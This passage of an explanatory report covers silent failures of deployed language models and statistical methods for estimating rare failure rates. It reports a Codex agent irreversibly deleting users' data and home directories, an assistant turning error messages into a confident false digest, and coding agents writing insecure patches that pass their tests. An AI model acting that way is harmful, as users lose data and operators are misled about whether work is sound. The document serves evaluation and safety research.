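OpenAI's later admissions contain much less detail. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, a weak secondary source, that Sottiaux acknowledged on 15 May 2026 that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex over the previous 48 hours. One user wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* that the model felt like GPT-5.3. A reply asked people to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send in the session ID. This makes a report easier to investigate, but it excludes faults that appear only in long or old sessions, such as the loss of accuracy after repeated compaction or the Claude Code bug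 in stale sessions.

After the July 2026 launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, Sottiaux admitted that some existing multi-agent workflows, in which several agents share a task, had regressed. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* includes this admission alongside complaints about usage limits and the app's layout, but gives no cause or measurement of the regression. The Decoder also describes two reports that the model had irreversibly deleted users' data on its own.

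That same month, 24tv.ua's *Будьте обрежені* reported that Codex had erased users' home directories, which hold their documents and downloads. According to Sottiaux, the model tried to make a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the home directory, then deleted the home directory by mistake. This happened only when users had given Codex full access to the computer and turned off automatic review. Sottiaux called such cases very rare and promised a detailed report.

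OpenAI can describe an ordinary outage far more precisely, because service monitoring records failed requests. OpenAI (2026) reports that an outage on 23 July lasted from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. and attributes it to failed network maintenance. OpenAI (2026) attributes another outage two days later to an incompatible configuration update and gives the times of its two periods of errors to the minute.

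### Five kinds of silent failure in one agent

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The software that runs it, called the harness, adds more places where an error can go unnoticed. Wei Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* covers a personal assistant that Wu built and operates. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, draws on eight model providers and sends its results to a messaging app. Wu analysed 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which the system was failing while every automated indicator looked normal. Where the duration is known, the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

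Wu sorts the incidents by the way the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirks | 1 | Correct code behaves differently on the live machine | An old version of the command shell disabled a monitoring script's own alarm |
| B. Mistaken design assumptions | 4 | The live system differs from what the programmer assumed | A function looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
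| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | One layer discards an error or strips out its cause | A used-up quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| D. Fabrication | 4 | The system turns an internal error or unlabelled data into plausible, false text | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
| E. Omitted steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Somebody skips an operational step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the fault | A new daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

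The 60-day silence was a Class E failure. Backups to an external disk kept failing because the operating system denied access to programs started by the scheduler. It also denied access to some diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as normal.

Wu considers Class D the most dangerous. One of its incidents began in a nightly job that uses a language model to extract themes from about 290 notes and then to combine them into a digest:

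1. Text copied from the web contained half of a two-part character code, which is invalid on its own. The program crashed while writing a request to the model, so it sent only part of the request.
2. The receiving software rejected the incomplete request with an error, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job's logging function printed the error to standard output, the channel a program uses for its results, instead of standard error, the channel for diagnostic messages.
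4. The next program read standard output, took the error messages for themes and stored them.
5. The model that writes the digest had instructions to look for connections across fields. It received a list of error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a website that hosts AI models.
6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

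No alarm went off and every test passed. Wu made several repairs, the most important of which changed one line of code so that log messages went to standard error. Evaluating the model alone, with correct notes as input, would not have revealed the fault.

Class D is less uniform than Wu suggests. In one of its four incidents, the model call had failed, and an ordinary script produced the misleading text by filtering leftover headings. That weakens the claim that the class is specific to language models.

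Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how well the system's automated governance checks could catch them. These checks are rules about how the system should be set up and behave, and are separate from its unit tests. The checks in place before each incident would have fully caught none of the 15 and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases the problem was of a kind that no check had covered. The checks added after each incident would at least partly block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases.

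The zero is less informative than it looks, because any failure the checks stopped would not have become an incident or entered the sample. The 87% is a judgement by the people who wrote the checks, not an observed recurrence rate. Even if the 15 incidents were a random sample, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 96%. Wu reports better evidence for adding checks. No failure recurred once an automatic scan of the whole codebase covered it, although the scans had been running for a few weeks at most. By contrast, a mistake that Wu had fixed in one place reappeared in eight others two days later.

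Sixty-seven of the checks had passed for months because they were running an empty command. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking a rule and seeing that the new check for it did not fail. Wu now tests every new check this way.

Wu estimates that the system's owner, who was unusually attentive, discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output, but describes this share as qualitative. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without an independent reviewer, and Claude had also helped build the system and write the incident reports and the paper. The frequencies describe only one assistant on one computer, but the mechanisms could well occur elsewhere, since many systems pass one program's output to a model as input.

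### Insecure code that passes its tests

A larger study, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), tested for silent failures experimentally. The researchers gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that organise one or more language models into a coding agent. In 85 tasks, the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in the other 65 it had to repair a real vulnerability. Every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers removed 20 runs without valid output, which left 1,030 execution traces, each a record of one framework's work on one task.

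A trace counted as a candidate silent failure if the code parsed without errors and passed the available functional tests but failed at least one of two security checks. The first check was Bandit, a program that scans Python code for known weaknesses. The second was a risk score with a threshold of 15. The score adds points for untrusted input and for dangerous operations. It multiplies the points for an operation by 1.5 if untrusted input is present and by 1.3 if the operation matches the weakness the task was about. It adds 10 points if the original weakness remains and subtracts up to 10 for safe practices. A patch that passes input from a web request to a shell command, in a task about exactly that weakness, would score 4 + (10 × 1.5 × 1.3) + 10 = 33.5.

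This produced 252 candidates. The first author reviewed them all by hand, rejecting 82 and confirming 170. Of the confirmed cases, 131 were clear failures and 39 were partial defences that still left a plausible attack. One agent, asked to fix code that built a shell command from outside input, added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous command. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless input.

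A second author independently judged 35 cases and gave the same verdict in 28. Bai and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for the verdict and the type of failure combined, and 0.63 for the verdict alone. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. The second author rejected three of the 27 cases the first had accepted and accepted two of the eight the first had rejected, so the total is probably about right for the candidates reviewed, although some individual verdicts are doubtful.

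In 82 of the 170 failures (48%), the agent left out a necessary protection. In 52 (31%) it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 (21%) it added a defence that did not fully work. The researchers rated 22 failures as critical.

The 170 silently insecure patches found in 1,030 traces (16.5%) cannot be used to estimate how often agents write such patches in real use, especially with newer models. The traces include code that failed to parse or failed its tests, so the share among patches that passed would be higher. The researchers also reviewed only the patches that their checks had flagged, so they may have missed other failures. On the other hand, every task involved a security weakness, which is not true of ordinary programming, and in two of the three rounds the researchers chose tasks to fill out their categories. These choices suit a study of how such failures happen.

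The 170 failures are also not independent. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the failures. Some tasks were therefore much riskier than others, but the study cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the model because all seven frameworks used the same model and closely related prompts.

Some frameworks include a reviewer agent that checks the other agents' work, and in the confirmed cases it rarely flagged the weakness. Selection also affects this result, because if a reviewer caught a weakness and the agents fixed it, the final patch would be secure and would not be among the 170. Measuring how often reviewers help would require counting the weaknesses in the code before review.

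### Which failures get published

Some failures are easier than others to notice, to explain and to publish. If n₁ failures of one kind and n₂ of another occur, and fractions q₁ and q₂ reach publication, then the first kind's share of published reports is

n₁q₁ / (n₁q₁ + n₂q₂)

Published reports can over-represent faults that are easy to notice. Suppose 100 faults garble some of the text and another 100 make answers slightly worse but still plausible. If half of the garbling faults and one in twenty of the others are published, readers will see 50 reports of garbled text and five of worse answers. Garbled text will then seem to account for 91% of faults, when its true share is 50%. This may be why both Anthropic and OpenAI have described replies that switched language, since a user can recognise that symptom from a single example.

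Published incidents also lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which a failure could have occurred. OpenAI comes closest to providing one. It reports that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and it describes withdrawing one. These numbers don't give a reliable failure rate, because five updates are very few and the other four could have had faults that nobody noticed. The Codex figure of 0.25% of sessions has a denominator, but it applies to a single bug that the team had already found.

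Complaints are also more likely to reveal faults that users dislike. The GPT-4o update pleased the people in the A/B test. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted to a different kind of silent error. It had undercounted most subscribers' use of two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, when applying their usage limits. After the correction, subscribers reached their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol. The complaints quoted in Clubic's *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2* are about the correction, which some subscribers took for a hidden price rise.

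## Sampling evaluation sets so that rare inputs are counted

An evaluator who draws test items at random from a service's own logs knows what share of traffic each item represents, and can therefore estimate a failure rate, which can't be done from published incidents alone. But a random sample contains very few rare inputs. To include more of them, the evaluator can use *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the traffic into slices, drawing a separate random sample from each, and weighting the results by each slice's share of traffic. Survey statisticians worked out much of the theory in the 1930s, and it applies to language models with little change.

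Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about documents and receives 100,000 requests a month. Ordinary requests make up 97% of the traffic, requests about long documents 2%, and requests in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training) 1%. The assistant fails on 2% of ordinary requests, 10% of requests about long documents and 30% of requests in the low-resource language. The evaluator does not know these failure rates yet and can have at most 1,000 replies graded.

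### Slices and traffic weights

The evaluator first lists the slices, using past incidents, complaints and knowledge of the product. Software can also search for slices. Each slice needs a definition that depends only on the request, so that a program can sort the logs before anyone grades a reply. Each request also has to fall into exactly one slice, so here the evaluator puts long documents in the low-resource language into the language slice.

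The traffic weights come from counting requests in the logs. With 100,000 requests, chance would shift the estimate of a 1% weight by only about 0.03 percentage points. Errors in sorting requests by language matter more. Suppose the language detector finds every request in the low-resource language but also wrongly flags 0.5% of all other requests. It will then flag about 1.5% of traffic, and a third of those requests will be in other languages. The slice will look bigger and easier than it is. Reading a hundred flagged requests would reveal the problem. Requests that the detector misses are harder to find, because they are scattered among the other 98 or 99% of traffic.

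### How many items each slice needs

If the evaluator sampled in proportion to traffic, the sample would contain 970 ordinary requests, 20 long documents and 10 requests in the low-resource language. The standard error for the language slice would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or 14.5 percentage points.

With so few items, even the standard error is hard to trust. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 long documents produces a failure. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator knew that the assistant never fails on long documents. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative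 that does not shrink to zero width when every item passes. For 20 items without a failure, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%. For three failures in ten items, it runs from 11% to 60%, which is too wide to be very useful.

To set a minimum count, the evaluator picks the largest acceptable standard error, s, and solves the formula for the number of items:

n = p(1 − p) / s²

The failure rate p is unknown, but p(1 − p) is never larger than 0.25, its value at p = 0.5. A standard error of 3 points therefore requires at most 0.25 / 0.03², or about 278 items, from the slice. A standard error of 1 point could require 2,500. The evaluator uses 300 items for each of the two rare slices and the remaining 400 for ordinary requests. This is *oversampling*, because the rare slices make up 60% of the test but 3% of the traffic.

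### Drawing and grading the items

Within each slice, the evaluator draws requests at random. A month of logs holds about 1,000 requests in the low-resource language, so the evaluator can easily draw 300. A service with 5,000 requests a month would have only 50 in that language, and its evaluator would have to pool six months of logs or accept a larger error.

Picking requests for variety or interest instead of at random distorts the sample. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes an internal benchmark drawn from about 100,000 monthly queries on a company's platform. Uniform random sampling preserved the mix of traffic, including its many near-duplicates. Methods that put diversity first distorted the mix of services because they treated filled-in copies of one template as different requests. The company chose a compromise that gave more variety than random sampling and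 less distortion than the diversity methods. To estimate a rate in real traffic, however, an evaluator needs a sample in which each logged request had a known chance of selection.

Grading errors can be as serious as sampling errors, and a bigger sample does not reduce them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judge models adds an error term that stays the same size however many items the evaluator collects. Suppose the true failure rate in the ordinary slice is 2%, and a judge model catches every real failure but also marks 2% of good replies as failures. The measured failure rate will be about 4%, twice the true rate. People who can read the low-resource language should grade at least some of its replies, because a judge model may well be weak in the same language as the assistant.

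### From slice results to an overall rate

On average, the 1,000 graded items will give these results:

| Slice | Traffic weight | Items | Failures | Failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 400 | 8 | 2% | 0.7 points |
| Long documents | 2% | 300 | 30 | 10% | 1.7 points |
| Low-resource language | 1% | 300 | 90 | 30% | 2.6 points |

The evaluator should report each row separately, with its item count and interval, before computing any total. The raw total is 128 failures in 1,000 items, or 12.8%. That figure depends on how the evaluator chose to split the items, and it is more than five times the failure rate that users experience. *Reweighting* multiplies each slice's rate by its traffic weight:

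0.97 × 2% + 0.02 × 10% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.44%

The standard error of the reweighted rate is

SE = √( w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + w₃²p₃(1 − p₃)/n₃ )

which comes to 0.68 points. With a proportional split it would have been 0.48. Nearly all of the increase comes from the ordinary slice, where 400 items now stand for 97% of the traffic. One extra failure among them raises the overall estimate by 0.24 points, while one extra failure in the low-resource language raises it by 0.003. As a measure of the overall rate, the 1,000 items are only as good as a random sample of about 515. In return, the error for the low-resource language is less than a fifth of what it was.

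The proportional split is better for a company that only wants to track its overall failure rate, but it could hide a 30% failure rate in one language.

### When a slice shows no failures

If the failure rate is p, n independent items will all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. By this *rule of three*, after n items without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For example, if a system handles 300 long documents without a failure, its failure rate on long documents is below 1% with 95% confidence. This means that a system with a failure rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand.

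Ruling out rare failures requires very large samples. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes 29,956 items without a failure. A system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 items, and after one failure the evaluator would need about 47,400 items in total for the same bound.

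Kaur compares these requirements with eight public safety benchmarks, the largest of which has 2,100 items. A system that produces harmful output once in 10,000 prompts would get a perfect score on that benchmark 81% of the time. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, it would do so 95% of the time. Seven of the eight benchmarks are still large enough to rule out a kind of harm that occurs on 1% of prompts, which takes 299 items with no harmful output at the same confidence level. These calculations assume that the prompts are independent.

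Stratification can reduce the number of test items needed if the evaluator has good reason to think that a failure happens in only one slice. The low-resource language accounts for 1% of traffic, so 300 items in that language without a failure would bound the slice's failure rate at 1% and its contribution at 1 in 10,000 of all requests. But this doesn't bound failures in the other slices, and 400 ordinary items without a failure could only put the ordinary slice's contribution below about 73 in 10,000. For rates far below 1 in 10,000, evaluators use methods such as importance sampling of outputs, which makes rare outputs more common in a test and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

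### Optimal allocation and severity

The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman published the best-known method for dividing a fixed number of items among slices. *Neyman allocation* gives each slice items in proportion to wσ, where w is the slice's traffic weight and σ is the standard deviation of its scores. For results marked pass or fail, σ = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. A slice gets more items if it is large or if its results vary a lot. A slice where every reply passes or every reply fails needs hardly any.

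In the example, wσ is 0.1358 for ordinary requests, 0.0060 for long documents and 0.0046 for the low-resource language. The optimal split is therefore 928, 41 and 31.

| Split of 1,000 items | Error, long documents | Error, low-resource language | Error, overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (970/20/10) | 6.7 points | 14.5 points | 0.48 points |
| Neyman (928/41/31) | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 0.46 points |
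| Minimum counts (400/300/300) | 1.7 points | 2.6 points | 0.68 points |

Neyman allocation improves the overall estimate by only 0.02 points and leaves an error of 8.2 points in the low-resource language. It is optimal for the overall rate, which barely depends on the rare slices.

Severity can justify a different split. Suppose a failure on a long document does five times as much harm as an ordinary failure, and a failure in the low-resource language does 20 times as much, perhaps because its speakers have nowhere else to check the answer. To estimate total harm as precisely as possible, an evaluator should multiply each wσ by the relative harm of a failure in that slice. The optimal split becomes 527, 117 and 356, which is fairly close to the split with minimum counts. People will disagree about how harmful each kind of failure is, but treating every failure alike is also a judgement.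 A slice can contain both trivial and serious failures, so graders should also record severity for each item.

Severity also affects how many clean items an evaluator needs to justify release. Kaur defines a loss ratio, which is the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Suppose the ratio is 100, and the evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 (unacceptable) or half that (acceptable). The evaluator would then need 92,097 clean items. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, 915 would be enough.

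### Measured savings

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations, which the evaluator does not know before grading. The evaluator can grade a small pilot sample, estimate the standard deviations from it, and allocate the remaining items accordingly. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) sets out this procedure for deciding how many times to ask a model each question, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes a version that updates the allocation as grades come in. Pilots are risky when failures are rare. A pilot of 20 ordinary requests would show no failures about two-thirds of the time, and the estimated standard deviation would then be zero. An evaluator who followed the formula would stop sampling the slice that contains 97% of the traffic, unless every slice had a minimum count.

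Another approach is to use a cheaper model to predict where results will vary. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reported accurate estimates from a method that picks which items to label in this way. But when Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted that kind of method to longer generated answers, it did no better than random sampling. In their own method, a small model answers each question ten times. They group the questions by how much those answers differ in meaning, and grade more items from the groups where the small model is less consistent. They matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels on four benchmarks, an average of 22.9% fewer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 chosen at random.

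Much of that gain came from the allocation. In a comparison on one benchmark, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) was 91.4% of random sampling's with proportional allocation, 83.7% with their rule, and 82.8% with an ideal rule that knew the true standard deviations. At one budget, their rule had a lower error than the ideal one (80.7% against 85.7%), presumably because of simulation noise, so gaps of a few points between the rules mean little. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, which makes them easier to grade than most real requests.

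Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used a judge model's confidence to decide how many answers people should grade in each group. Across 19 question-answering systems, the mean squared error ranged from 49.5% lower than with proportional allocation to 71.7% higher. In the worst case, the judge rated one group of answers as almost certainly well supported, so the rule cut the number of human labels there from 25 to five. Human graders found that 23% of those answers were not supported. A rare-input failure that the judge also confidently rated as a good answer would be just as easy to miss.

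As a simpler starting point, Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend sorting the answers into groups by judge score and sampling each group in proportion to its size. In eight comparisons based on human preferences, this reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with not using the scores. An evaluator can do this within each slice after setting the minimum counts. With few labels, it is better to use few groups, because dividing a budget of 100 labels among ten groups in each of four task categories would leave most groups with two labels.

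Savings also depend on how much the slices differ in how well the judge explains human ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates the benefit of sending different shares of two slices to human reviewers. If the judge explains 80% of the variation in human ratings in one slice and 10% in the other, using different shares saves up to 12.9% of the human labels. If it explains 60% and 30%, the saving is just over 2%.

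*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a smaller benchmark for a data analysis agent at Meta that has tens of thousands of monthly users. The full benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. She and Lin used the results of earlier runs to rank the questions by difficulty, then chose questions from across the whole range. With 200 questions, the estimated score was off by 1.43 points on average, compared with 1.79 for a random subset of the same size. A random subset needed about 250 questions to do as well. They did not measure how often the smaller test would miss a regression. A rare slice with five questions in the full benchmark would have about two left, so a subset that estimates the total score well could still be almost useless for that slice.

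### Weights that move and slices that overlap

Traffic weights go out of date as inputs drift. An evaluator who kept the results for each slice separate can update the overall rate with new weights, without grading anything new. But reweighting cannot correct for a change inside a slice, such as long contracts replacing long novels. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that natural shifts in what users ask correlate with worse performance after release, although this does not establish that the shifts caused the decline.

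The system can also change the weights. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users and a model together produce the mix of prompts, whereas a fixed benchmark uses the same prompts for every model. Suppose a new version of the assistant fails on 6% of long documents instead of 10% and is otherwise the same. With the old weights, the overall failure rate falls from 2.44% to 2.36%. But if people notice the improvement and submit more long documents, raising their share of traffic to 6%, the overall rate will rise to 2.52%, although the assistant has not become worse at anything. An evaluator should report the rate with both the old and new weights.

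Overlapping slices cause a different error. If long documents in the low-resource language counted towards both rare slices, the weights would add up to more than 100%. The evaluator can assign each request to one slice, as in the example, or create a separate slice for every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly. Five yes-or-no properties produce 32 slices, which would require 9,600 items at 300 per slice.

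The slices can also overlap if the evaluator weights each item by one divided by its probability of selection. Suppose the evaluator independently draws 300 of 2,000 long documents (15%) and 300 of 1,000 requests in the low-resource language (30%). A request that belongs to both groups is selected unless both draws miss it, so its probability of selection is 1 − (0.85 × 0.70), or 40.5%. It should have a weight of about 2.5 in the overall estimate, compared with about 6.7 for a long document in another language.

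### Near-duplicate items

Every standard error so far assumes independent items. This assumption is most likely to fail on rare slices, because evaluators who are short of real requests often add paraphrases, translations or filled-in templates.

The *design effect* is the factor by which grouping related items increases the variance of an estimate. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the 300 items in the low-resource language came from 30 templates with ten variants each, and ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7. The effective sample size would be about 81, and the standard error would be 5.1 points instead of 2.6.

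*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case of correlated questions. It generates about 45 questions from each rule, and results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.90. The design effect is therefore about 40, so the whole benchmark is about as informative as 130 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for the correlation widens the 95% confidence interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. Three leading models with nearly equal scores were statistically indistinguishable.

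*Clustered standard errors* correct for this without a separate estimate of ρ. For each group, add up the differences between its items' scores and the average score, and call the sum D. With G groups and n items in total,

SE = √(D₁² + D₂² + … + D_G²) / n

If the items in a group tend to pass or fail together, their differences from the average add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller measures this effect for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates each question into several languages. It was 1.10 times on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage.

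The correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Thirty templates would fall below that minimum, so the evaluator should write more templates with fewer variants of each. Generating several answers to the same request helps a little, because it averages out the randomness in the model's replies. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly over the questions, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third. More answers could reduce it by at most two-thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variance.

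### Inputs missing from the logs

Reweighting works only for requests that had some chance of being selected. Logs don't include requests for a feature that hasn't launched or attacks that nobody has tried. Speakers of the low-resource language may also have given up after a few bad answers, in which case the 1% weight understates how many people would use the assistant in that language if it worked.

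Evaluators can also write rare inputs. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes test sets that combine real prompts, expert-written prompts for situations that real queries rarely cover, and synthetic prompts that fill the remaining gaps. About 65% of each set stays fixed between rounds so that results remain comparable. Because written prompts have no traffic weight, their failures should be reported separately from the overall rate.

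A clean result on written prompts is also weak evidence about real traffic unless there is evidence that the two are alike. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another safety benchmark, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. These benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

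## Estimating failure probabilities too small to observe directly

A test set can contain exactly the right request and still miss a failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same request well thousands of times before it answers badly. If each request fails independently with probability e, the chance of at least one failure in n requests is

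1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

At a failure rate of one in a million, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. A service with a million requests a day averages one failure a day and has a 63% chance of at least one each day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a rate of one in a million means about 2,500 failures a day, and one in a billion means two or three.

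The rule of three can put an upper limit on such a rate, but estimating the rate directly requires enough failures to count. When e is small, the standard error as a fraction of e is about 1/√(ne), so a standard error of 10% of e takes about 100 observed failures. That means about a million replies for a rate of one in 10,000, and about 100 billion for one in a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also gives the 100 billion figure.

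### Rare inputs and rare replies

Two assistants can both fail on one in 10,000 requests for different reasons. One might always fail on a kind of request that makes up 0.01% of traffic, while the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any request.

The first assistant's failures are hard to evaluate because the inputs that cause them are hard to find. One reply to such an input is enough to show the failure, so oversampling the right slice works well. With the second assistant, every slice looks equally good and no choice of inputs helps, so the evaluator has to study many possible replies to the same request. A user who gets a bad answer from the second assistant can usually get a good one by asking again, which never works with the first. But someone who wants a harmful answer from the second assistant can also keep asking until they get one.

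Most systems fall between these extremes. Each request has its own failure probability, and the overall rate is the average of those probabilities over traffic.

### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testing a single reply per request can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without tricks to get around refusals. They took one reply per request with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Then they sampled 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, which draws tokens without altering the model's probabilities. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted replies scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

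| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% is a share of requests, not replies, and a request that draws a harmful reply once in 10,000 times has a 63% chance of appearing in the right-hand column. The comparison also changes both the number of replies and the randomness of each. Still, the models had been safety-trained, and a test with one reply per request would have made four of them look almost perfectly safe. It could also have ranked the models wrongly, since Llama-3.1-8B overtook Qwen2.5-7B in the number of requests with harmful replies only after about 1,000 replies per request.

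### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute and still gives poor estimates of failure rates below about one in 1,000. Importance sampling draws replies from a different model, the *proposal*, which fails more often than the target model. It then weights each failure to correct for the higher failure rate, much as reweighting corrects for an oversampled slice.

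Write p(x) for the probability that the target model gives the reply x, and q(x) for the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The target's failure rate on a request is then

μ = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

where the sums run over all possible replies. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, but it turns the rate into an average over replies from the proposal. The evaluator can therefore draw k replies from the proposal and calculate

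μ̂ = (1/k) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is μ, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the target can. The evaluator computes p(x) and q(x) by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens under each model.

In an invented example, a model fails on a request once in 10,000 replies, giving harmful reply A with probability 0.00008 and harmful reply B with probability 0.00002. The last column shows the standard error, in failures per 10,000 replies, of an estimate from 100 replies when the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

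| Replies drawn from | Chance of A | Chance of B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.00008 | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Good proposal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| Poor proposal | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.00016 | 20 | 20 |

The good proposal produces a failure half the time. If 50 of its 100 replies are failures, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100, or one in 10,000. Direct sampling would need about a million replies for the same precision.

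The poor proposal also produces failures half the time, but almost always with A. In 9,999 of every 10,000 runs, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.00008, which is 20% too low. In the remaining run, a single B adds 20/100 to the estimate and makes it about 2,000 times too high. The estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is four times that of direct sampling.

Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts:

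Var(μ̂) = (μ²/k) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's replies that are failures, and χ² measures how much its mix of failures differs from the target's. The bracketed term equals 1 for the good proposal and about 40,000 for the poor one, although r is the same for both.

An evaluator who ran the poor proposal once would probably miss the problem. Every failure in the batch would be an A with the same weight, so the usual check for a few dominant weights would not reveal it. The failures that contribute most to the variance are the least likely to be sampled. Long replies make uneven weights more likely, because a reply's weight is the product of the target-to-proposal probability ratios of all its tokens. If the target gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130.

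### Estimates checked against brute force

Angell and colleagues built their proposal distribution by altering a copy of the target model to produce harmful replies more often, then blending it with the original to keep the importance weights even. With 1,000 replies per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. They report similar agreement across their tests, which also covered flattery and made-up facts, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They say 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

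The reference values are least reliable for rare failures, where the method would be most useful. Ten failures in 10,000 replies give a 95% interval from about 5 to 18 per 10,000, and at a rate of one in 10,000, the same number of replies would be expected to contain only one failure. The comparison also leaves out requests where direct sampling found no failure. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 would enter the comparison only about one time in ten, and its reference value would then be at least ten times too high. The agreement is good evidence for rates above about one in 1,000, but it doesn't validate the smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion.

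Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures whose probability they could calculate in another way. In their main test, a reply counts as a failure if it contains a particular token. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so each reply provides information about the target token even if that token never appears. This gave them accurate reference values for probabilities as low as one in a billion.

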